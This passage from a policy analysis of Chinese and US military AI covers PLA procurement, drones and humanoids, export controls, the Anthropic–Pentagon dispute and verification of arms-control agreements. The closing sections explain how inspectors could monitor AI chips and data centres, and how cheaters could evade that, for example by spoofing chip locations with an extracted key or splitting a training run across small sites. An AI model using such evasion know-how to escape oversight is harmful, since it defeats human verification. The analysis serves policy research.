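None of these limits applies to software at headquarters. A model that helps officers plan an attack or direct a hundred drones can run there on ordinary servers powered by a generator.

### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to attract companies that have not supplied it before. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 to study what the PLA wants from AI. The researchers found the requests with keywords and a language model, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

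The PLA wanted AI for a wide range of uses, from tracking submarines to making deepfakes. Several requests concerned groups of uncrewed machines. The PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and for communications for mixed swarms. The researchers found a few requests for robot dogs, but only for observation and surveillance.

Their study is a weak guide to robot soldiers in particular, because they largely set aside requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later. They also saw no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. A request also doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system or that a unit adopted it.

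Later documents name particular language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a system that would use DeepSeek to command an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster". Of the published requests, this one comes closest to having a chatbot's model direct fighting machines. But it was for command and control software, which could run on a server at a command post. Other units wanted DeepSeek for translation, propaganda and hacking practice.

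House investigators found similar requests in 2026, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In January the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support development work with DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice in May required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on an internal military network, where developers would use them to write software and build AI agents. The investigators did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

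In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Taipei Times (2025), which published a Reuters review of Chinese papers, patents and tenders, notes that the workings of such systems are a state secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether DeepSeek's model helps drive the P60 or only processes its orders. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the claimed speed does not show whether the assessments were good.

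These projects are also a small part of what the PLA buys. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of notices that called for DeepSeek over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen notices for DeepSeek and one for Qwen.

PLA buyers have been just as open about wanting American chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with Qwen-32B and a DeepSeek model of 70 billion weights. DeepSeek made a model of that size by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so the laboratory probably meant to build on weights an American company had released for free. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the commercial data firm WireScreen, examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records and traces a network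 of 374 companies. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies named specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800.

Costello found that the controls had caused friction and shortages. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at NUDT, said in 2024 that they had affected research there "to some degree". Nvidia says the quantities of chips involved are tiny. Its spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

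That comparison fits training a frontier model better than running one. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter model in the example above. A laboratory with that many chips could run a stolen model for a small staff. Export controls cannot reliably stop a purchase of 16 chips, but they have a better chance of slowing the Chinese companies whose models the PLA adopts.

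### Chinese humanoids and robot wolves

For the September 2026 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese records on military humanoids, including tenders, patents, academic papers and company documents. It found growing interest but no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. In May 2025 the PLA issued a tender for one humanoid, with installation and training. A notice four months later, with an NUDT contact address, was for a system for robotic perception and dexterous handling. Reuters could not tell whether anyone had filled either order.

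An August 2025 paper by NUDT researchers gives the clearest picture of how the PLA might use such machines. They modelled two assault teams attacking an occupied building with six robots between them. The robots, which might be humanoids, robot dogs or small vehicles, would clear the building room by room alongside soldiers. The researchers expected the equipment to be available in five to 10 years. They did not say what weapons the robots would carry or what the robots would do if they met civilians.

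Norinco displayed its own humanoid in early December 2026. State television broadcast footage of a robot in a helmet and body armour crawling forward, placing a dummy demolition charge and waving on three four-legged "robot wolves". Mint (2026) reported that there are prototypes for combat engineering, reconnaissance and chemical defence. A small new robot wolf is meant to carry explosives and blow itself up.

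A person seems to have controlled at least part of this. In one scene described in Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*, the robot copied the movements of a reporter wearing a motion-tracking suit. She explained that people could lend the machine their experience while the humanoid "brain" was still unfinished. Global Times is a state newspaper with reason to praise the robot, but it also quoted a military commentator, Song Zhongping, who judged from the film that the robot still needed human control to avoid obstacles.

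The film publicised the Zhuhai air show, China's largest, which was due to open on 7 December. AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) reported that analysts expected the show to be more about sending signals to rivals than about sales. 中华网's *中国机器狼群亮相珠海航展 无人作战新纪元* (2026) reported that a pack of robot wolves had already appeared on 2 December, some carrying guns on their backs and others carrying sensors or boxes. On the eve of the show, *China prezintă costume robotizate de luptă, inspirate din science-fiction* (2026), a Romanian news report, said that Norinco was presenting its humanoid for both logistics and combat. It quoted Collin Koh, a security researcher in Singapore, as saying that nobody yet knew how well China could make its new systems work together.

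The Zhuhai air show brought a public prototype and a new exploding robot, but no sign of a humanoid that selects its own targets. According to The Straits Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*, it was also unclear whether any military unit had received a humanoid.

Humanoids may enter service behind the front sooner than in combat. The state aircraft maker AVIC is developing one to load missiles onto planes. AVIC staff said two or three of the robots could do a job that now takes four to six people (Feng, 2026, *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications*). An airbase has flat floors, plenty of electricity and staff who can help a robot that gets stuck.

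### How Unitree copied without stealing

China's best-known robot company built its success partly on research that the American military funded and American universities published. Martina (2026) reported this for Reuters in August in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, using interviews with a former US defence technology official and three leading researchers from the project.

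Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to improve robots. In 2016 a team at the University of Pennsylvania removed a robot dog's heavy central gearbox and put motors in its legs. With less gearing, the motors could sense the ground pushing back, and the robot could adjust its step. The team built on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had funded. In 2019 the MIT laboratory presented the Mini Cheetah, a small robot dog that could do backflips.

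Ben Katz, who helped develop the Mini Cheetah, had described its motor units in his master's thesis a few months earlier. Within six months he found Chinese copies for sale online. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited earlier MIT and Pennsylvania research in his thesis in 2016, the year he started the company. Katz said the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go robots matched those of the Mini Cheetah almost "to the millimetre", according to NDTV's *How China Leveraged US Funding To Turn Robot Dogs Into $9 Billion*. Unitree says it developed its motors and other main parts independently.

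Reuters concluded that Unitree had done nothing underhanded, because the researchers had published their findings for others to use. Joao Ramos, who worked at the MIT laboratory at the same time as Katz, thought Unitree had copied the robot's design but gave the company full credit for turning a research machine into a reliable product. Unitree's Go2 went on sale in 2023 for $1,600. In 2025 the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids.

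The army's funding also led to an American company. Gavin Kenneally, one of the Pennsylvania researchers, co-founded Ghost Robotics, which sells tougher robot dogs to US special forces, but in small numbers and at high prices. Both companies had access to the research, but Unitree also had suppliers of motors, gears and other parts clustered near its base in Hangzhou, and the Chinese government had backed robotics for years. Katz never put his motor units into production because he thought nobody would buy them.

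Secrecy might have slowed Unitree down, since the motor copies appeared so soon after Katz's thesis. But a competitor could still have bought an American robot dog and taken it apart, and secrecy would also have kept the research from other American engineers. The American robotics researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted the government to help companies turn research into products faster, and none wanted it to keep such work secret.

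The lesson applies less well to AI models. Unlike a robot design, model weights are useful without a factory. Customers can also dismantle any robot on the market, but those who use a model through an API never receive its weights. Unitree's rise is therefore stronger evidence against guarding robot research than against guarding weights.

Unitree says its products are for civilians, and in 2022 it signed a pledge not to arm robots. Chinese state television has nevertheless shown a modified Unitree robot carrying a gun on an exercise with PLA troops; the pledge did not bind whoever added the gun. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies.

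### Why drones are ahead of humanoids

A small drone avoids most of the problems that hold humanoids back. It flies over rubble and closed roads, a cheap flight controller keeps it level, and an attack drone only has to work for minutes before it destroys itself. The type both sides use most in Ukraine costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024, while Unitree, one of the largest humanoid makers, sold about 5,500 humanoids in 2025.

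Drones also need much less intelligence. A pilot flies the drone by watching its camera and marks a vehicle on the screen. A small image-recognition program then follows the vehicle from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link over the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The true gain may be smaller, but the program needs only a cheap circuit board to run.

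These drones are only semi-autonomous. Letting the software also pick the targets would require little new hardware and would mainly depend on a commander being willing to accept the software's mistakes.

The PLA's documents fit this pattern. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when it attacks other drones and light aircraft. CSET's researchers found requests for drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market. A stolen American model might coordinate a swarm better than DeepSeek, or write the swarm's software faster, but it would add little to the tracking program in each drone, which Chinese engineers can already build.

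Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that ground robots on wheels, tracks or four legs would generally be cheaper than humanoids for scouting and carrying supplies. Chou saw a use for humanoids inside buildings, tunnels and ships, where stairs, ladders and doors suit human bodies. Soldiers and civilians may be a few feet apart in those places, and a robot there would most need the judgment that small models lack. An army that cared little about killing civilians could send in cruder machines sooner.

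## Whether restriction has sped up military autonomy

The United States and China are both buying more machines that could fight with little human direction. Critics of the restrictions say that fear and the restrictions themselves are part of the reason. They argue that Americans hurry to build autonomous weapons first because they expect China to steal AI and arm itself with it, and that the Chinese hurry because they are cut off from foreign chips and models. Either claim could be true without the other.

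Three tests help to judge them.

- **Stated reasons.** If fear of theft or denial drives a programme, the officials who ask for the money should sometimes say so. This is weak evidence, because officials can hide their motives or exaggerate a threat to win votes.
- **Timing.** Programmes should speed up after restrictions begin, and by more than they were speeding up already.
- **Rival causes.** Nothing else that happened at the time should explain the change equally well. Countries that face no restrictions should have changed less.

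Restrictions and weapons programmes can also expand at the same time without one causing the other. An American official who fears China may favour both chip controls and drones.

### What the Pentagon wants to buy

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office the Pentagon created in 2025, runs the main American programme. It received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Trump administration requested up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That is about 240 times the 2026 amount, and nearly as much as the administration requested for the whole Marine Corps.

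Much of the increase comes from moving spending into one office. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request puts all the department's work on uncrewed systems under common oversight for the first time. Total spending on drones and defences against them is a better measure of growth. The Pentagon wanted to triple that spending to $74 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

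Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of the request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and staff | 4.3 | 8% |

Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for making machines act together by themselves. Some of the systems in the first row would also be autonomous weapons, but the breakdown does not show how many. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an Army conference in October to expect "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and into the millions" later. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target, and a person may steer it all the way. The Army's purchase of about 340,000 small drones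 for $1 billion comes to about $2,900 each.

Other plans aim more directly at autonomy. In January 2026 the Pentagon started Swarm Forge, a project to test tactics for using and countering autonomous drone swarms, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by October 2027. The Army then ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and machines for breaching obstacles, with a target of fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

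Congress may not fund most of this. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $53.6 billion in a separate package that the administration wanted to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Oliverio treats it as part of the ordinary budget request. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged on 5 December that the reconciliation bill would probably not pass. Senate appropriators had offered the DAWG an additional $3 billion, which would still be 13 times its 2026 budget.

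### How American officials invoke China

Competition with China was already a reason to build American military robots before Washington restricted China's access to chips. In May 2018 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, asked the Senate for more money and said that China and Russia were "investing heavily and very quickly" in robots and that "we are doing the same." Taipei Times' *US Army looks for robots, sparks industry battle* (2018) reports that the Army planned a fleet of 5,000 ground robots. Milley spoke a year before the United States restricted sales to Huawei and more than four years before the chip controls.

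Fear of theft was already present in 2018. American robot makers at a defence fair in Egypt saw what they took to be Chinese copies of their machines, and worries about China dominated a fight between an Israeli and an American company over Army contracts. The fear influenced which companies could sell robots to the Army, but there is less evidence that it created the Army's demand for them.

Replicator, the clearest case of an American autonomy programme built around China, moved slowly. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023, ten months after the chip controls. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more people". By 2025 the programme was struggling, with no permanent office or steady funding, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous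 warfare* (2026). The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and gave its work to the DAWG.

In 2026 officials talked more about recent wars. A budget official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones, cheaply and in large numbers. When Hegseth announced the new command, he cited Ukraine and the slowness of military purchasing, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In a December speech on the whole defence budget, he named Iran, Ukraine, Venezuela and operations against drug traffickers, as *US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026) reports.

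President Trump wrote on 2 December that China's military spending exceeded $4 trillion, including subsidies, and that with his full budget "nobody will be even close to competing with us", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027 to maintain military edge*. His figure is more than ten times the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of $314 billion for 2024.

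Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators in May that the rules on autonomous weapons needed updating both because of "what's possible by the adversary" and because of lessons from the war with Iran. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that his examples of useful autonomy included stopping Chinese hypersonic missiles from space.

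These officials feared Chinese ships, missiles and robots, or wanted to copy what worked in Ukraine. None of them gave the theft of an American model as a reason. Their statements fit an ordinary security dilemma over weapons, but do not support the narrower claim that guarding AI has led the Pentagon to build autonomous weapons.

The timing also counts against that claim. In December 2025 Trump loosened the chip controls by allowing sales of the H200. The record request for drones came four months later, after the war with Iran had begun. If restriction were the main force behind American programmes, the largest increase would probably not have come after the controls were loosened.

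### The humanoid that left on a stretcher

An American rush to match Chinese robot soldiers should show up most clearly in humanoids. In September 2025 the Army launched a competition for "militarized humanoids" that could work beside soldiers. It offered up to $490,000 in prizes and $1.25 million in possible follow-on awards (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). Together, these sums equal about 0.003 percent of the $53.6 billion drone request.

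The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. Kent reports in *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech* that nine of them demonstrated their technology at a Marine base in Virginia a year later. Only one of the five winners, IHMC Robotics, offered a complete humanoid. The others offered batteries, a power generator, touch sensors for fingertips, and software that turns a commander's intentions into actions for a robot.

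IHMC's robot, Alex, obeyed spoken orders to walk across a field. A person with a remote control then guided it through woods and over gravel. It picked up a small shovel but failed to put dirt in a bucket. Finally it collapsed, and people carried it away on a stretcher. Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Military Times that each of the Army's requirements went beyond current technology (*US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, 2026). He said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep going for 24 hours.

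The Army described the competition as a way to find out how mature commercial humanoids were, so progress in the commercial market is enough to explain its timing. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presents a larger award, a $24 million Pentagon contract to test the Phantom humanoid, as part of a contest between the United States and China. But a robot company benefits from describing its product that way, and $24 million is a small sum for the Pentagon.

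### China's plans before and after October 2022

China's military plans for AI also began before the chip controls. The national AI plan of 2017 gave AI a military role. In 2019 a Chinese defence white paper stated that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In October 2020 the Communist Party's leadership made "intelligentisation", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, part of its programme for modernising the PLA, with goals to meet by 2027.

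Washington announced its chip controls on 7 October 2022. Nine days later, Xi Jinping said in his report to the Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The timing doesn't show that the controls prompted his statement, because officials draft the report over many months and the passage continued a policy that was at least two years old.

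The PLA has clearly done more with autonomy since the controls began. Unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft were prominent at China's military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. To show that the controls sped this up, we would have to compare it with the years before them, and there is hardly enough public evidence to do that. The requests for bids that Georgetown's CSET used in its 2026 study all date from 2023 and 2024.

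An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), identified 343 AI contracts from 2020, before the controls. About a third concerned intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so the PLA was already spending heavily on autonomy. Researchers cannot directly compare that share with later years because the 2026 study left out most such vehicles.

The PLA also has domestic reasons to want AI. The CSET researchers argue that China's leaders do not trust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. The leaders hope AI will make up for their officers' limited combat experience. Those worries would exist even if Nvidia could sell China everything it makes.

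The same researchers do describe a cycle in which the two militaries respond to each other's new technology, and they note that some Chinese projects resemble Replicator. This is good evidence for an arms race in autonomy, but the PLA can respond to American drones whether or not Washington restricts chips.

### Self-reliance in chips and models

Chinese officials react strongly to the controls, and most of what they say concerns economic development and self-reliance. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Officials and state newspapers also speak of "stranglehold" technologies, those a foreign government could cut off. The usual remedy is to make the technology in China. In April 2025 Xi told the Party's leaders to master high-end chips and basic software for AI.

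China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, increases of 47 percent and then 69 percent. Those figures fit the view that the controls strengthened an existing policy. Beijing's decision to hold back H200 imports in 2026 is stronger evidence, because it left China with less computing power.

The PLA has turned towards domestic technology too. Taiwan News reports that analysts cited by Reuters call this a push for "algorithmic sovereignty", or less reliance on foreign software and equipment. PLA notices that mention DeepSeek became more common in 2025. But DeepSeek released R1 that January, and an army would probably try a good free model from its own country even if it could buy a foreign one.

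Showing that chip controls hastened Chinese weapons development would require connecting this self-reliance to a particular programme. A domestic supply of chips could plausibly let the PLA plan large systems without worrying that Washington will interrupt them, and companies that receive state money for chips may also work for the armed forces. Both effects would take years to reach weapons.

In the meantime, the controls seem to have hindered the PLA slightly, judging by the shortages Costello found. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. If he is right, the controls neither slow Chinese weapons much nor force the PLA to wait for Huawei, so they have little direct effect in either direction. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, which is a reason for caution. But he is probably right about most attack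 drones, because their small processors are far below the limits the controls set.

American policy may have had more effect on the people who build Chinese models. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a widely shared blog post about helping to build AI that would soon do his job as well as he could. He wrote that other companies would carry on if he stopped, so he had no choice but to "join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Zhang (2026) translates parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. In those passages Liu was writing about commercial models and did not mention weapons. He is only one engineer, but his post shows how American talk of a permanent lead can motivate a competitor.

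### Ukraine, Taiwan and cheap parts

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, eight months before the chip controls. Any increase in military autonomy since then could be a response to the war, the controls, or both. Looking at other countries helps to separate the two effects.

In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine a major factor in the revival of interest in military AI. By one estimate, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capital funds between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for all of 2024. The European Union, Israel, South Korea and Britain are building up their own industries. None of them faces chip controls like those on China, so restriction cannot have driven them. Chinese theft of American models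 is also not an obvious reason for a Polish or Israeli company to build drones.

Bego does support the critics on a related point, warning that AI companies' closer ties to their countries' armed forces could increase distrust and push countries further apart.

Taiwan gives the Chinese and American militaries a reason to want drones that has little to do with which country has the best AI models. In 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade the island by 2027. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Swarms of drones and uncrewed boats would delay the Chinese fleet while other forces arrived. Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish report, links these plans to the DAWG but doubts that they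 can explain a request for $54.6 billion.

Cheap technology has made such plans affordable. In 2026 American forces attacked Iran with LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs less than $100,000 and can fly a couple of thousand kilometres. American engineers developed it by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed 136. The political scientist Michael Horowitz said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Iran had itself drawn on West German technology from the 1980s. Countries under threat copy weapons that work, and in this case the United States copied one from a country that it has tried for decades to keep from getting advanced technology.

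Autonomous weapons are also older than the dispute. Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's rules on them, estimates in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have used such weapons since the early 1980s. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles when its crew turns on its automatic mode.

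These causes are enough to explain most of the growth in both countries, but restriction may also have contributed. If the chip controls had made the PLA's drone programmes 10 percent faster, nobody could detect it in the public record. A large effect should appear as a jump in Chinese programmes after 2022 that other countries at a similar stage did not share, and no one has shown that.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and "The Terminator"

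In one episode, China did use American policy on autonomous weapons as an argument within days. Anthropic had a contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and on 23 February 2026 Hegseth summoned the company and demanded that it drop the limits. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* points out that on the same day Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of distilling its models.

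Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* quotes his statement and Emil Michael's reply. Michael called Amodei a liar and accused him of trying to personally control the US military. He argued that the department would always obey the law and that no company should decide what the department may do.

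Michael made a more practical case to Pirate Wires. Trump's proposed missile shield, Golden Dome, would use interceptors in orbit that might have only 90 seconds to act. People could not find the missile, tell it from decoys and choose a weapon in that time, so software would have to. Michael said Anthropic was willing to accept this use. The disagreement was therefore more about who sets the limits and how general they are than about whether a machine may ever fire by itself.

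On 27 February Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, with six months to phase it out, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The next day the United States attacked Iran, with its forces reportedly still using Claude. A federal court in California later ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another version two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer.

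China's defence ministry used the quarrel on 11 March to criticise the unrestricted military use of AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said a world like the one in the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true", according to Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026).

Several Chinese commentators enjoyed seeing the US government treat Anthropic, which had long warned Washington about China, as a security threat. Some argued that AI companies had brought this on themselves by describing their models as vital to national security, which strengthened the state's claim to control them. The most uncomfortable criticism, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, was one that Americans usually make of Chinese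 companies: nobody can trust their AI if the government can demand unlimited access to it.

That criticism weakens one argument for denying China advanced AI. Amodei wants democracies to have the best AI partly because he expects them to use it with more restraint than China would. When the American government punishes a company for insisting on restraint, a Chinese official can easily dispute that expectation by pointing to the punishment.

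But Jiang was trying to persuade an international audience, so his words are poor evidence of what the PLA would build. Before the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the PLA had already asked for swarms of drones that could find, track and attack targets together. Chinese state media also did not treat every American step as an opportunity. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, Xinhua reported it in a few neutral paragraphs with no comment from Beijing.

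## Whether rivals could agree on limits

China's defence ministry has warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and in November 2026 the American treasury secretary said that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. If both governments believe this, they could agree to keep people involved in such decisions. But each would want to check that the other was complying, which would mean inspecting systems that the other is guarding from theft.

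### How much an inspector has to see

An inspector needs to see enough to catch cheating, but not enough to copy a system or learn how to defeat it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that whether this is possible depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and if the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

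| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the superpowers agreed limits in 1972 and checked them by satellite | Battleships: five navies agreed limits in 1922 and needed no inspectors |
| **Military version is hard to recognise** | Uranium enrichment: most countries let inspectors into their plants | Anti-satellite weapons: three rounds of American-Soviet talks failed between 1978 and 1989 |

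A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. American officials therefore thought that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons would require close inspections. They refused to allow such inspections because, by the 1980s, satellites had so many military and commercial uses that Soviet inspectors would have learned too much.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone". They reject the popular idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's aircraft or submarines, but an inspector who examined a frontier model's algorithms and training data would learn much of what a spy wants to know.

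Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that a state cannot protect its AI as fully as possible and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival. But some precautions, such as backup systems and better ways of tracing a cyberattack to its source, hardly threaten anyone.

### Why a drone is harder to check than a missile

A drone that waits for a person to approve each attack can have the same camera, computer and radio as one that doesn't. Inspectors could read the software to tell them apart, but a technician could install different software the next day. Reading the software would also show inspectors how the drone recognises targets, and so how to hide from it.

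Even after an attack, public information often doesn't show how far a person was involved, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones to kill people in Ukraine. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, published in the same week, cites experts who see no evidence that anyone uses such weapons yet. The sources may be using different definitions of "fully autonomous", since the Harpy has met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon for decades.

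In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check attacks without opening the weapons. The army would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. It would keep the recording and give an international body only a hash, a short code calculated from the recording that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would hand over the recording, and inspectors would recalculate the hash to confirm that the recording was the original. Inspectors would see a few past attacks but not the whole system. The method would not catch an army that made no recording, or that blamed a missing one on jamming.

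Vaynman and Volpe suggest deliberately making military AI recognisable. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel". Its members would put a digital mark on military AI systems, run them on distinctive hardware and isolated networks, and allow regular audits. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to follow the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with long-range rockets. Military and space rockets became easier to tell apart in the 1970s, when armies hid their missiles in underground silos while space agencies kept using open launch pads.

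The comparison is imperfect because the superpowers buried their missiles to protect them from attack and would have done so without any agreement, while an army gains nothing by marking its software. A mark would also identify only the systems that a state chose to declare. It would show that a drone was military, which is seldom in doubt, but not whether a person approves its targets. Vaynman and Volpe also propose that military systems keep a record of their reasoning that auditors can follow, which would help more.

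### Checking data centres step by step

Large models are easier to monitor than drones in one respect, because training them takes thousands of chips from a few manufacturers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two countries could check that neither was training a model above an agreed size.

To verify limits, each country would declare its AI chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Later chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, it must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because no signal travels faster than light. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could move the chip and use the key to answer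 from another computer in the approved place.

Excluding small sites from inspection is risky because a government could cheat by splitting one training run between many of them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too.

Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips do. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both countries trust, then work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose the limit were 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American export control on model weights. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of its top speed, performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year. If inspectors could explain 90 percent of that, the remainder would be about an eighth of the limit, so eight such data centres could still break the agreement by combining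 their unexplained time.

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. During training, chips have to exchange corrections to all the model's weights repeatedly. For a model as large as DeepSeek's, each exchange is about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which would take three hours over a gigabit connection. Text answers are tiny, so customers would hardly notice the slow connection. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. The slow connection would also help the lab's security staff by hindering anyone trying to copy the weights out.

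Scher and Thiergart's estimates of the time needed vary a great deal.

| Method | What it would show | Time needed, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Where the chips are | Could start at once, if governments allowed it |
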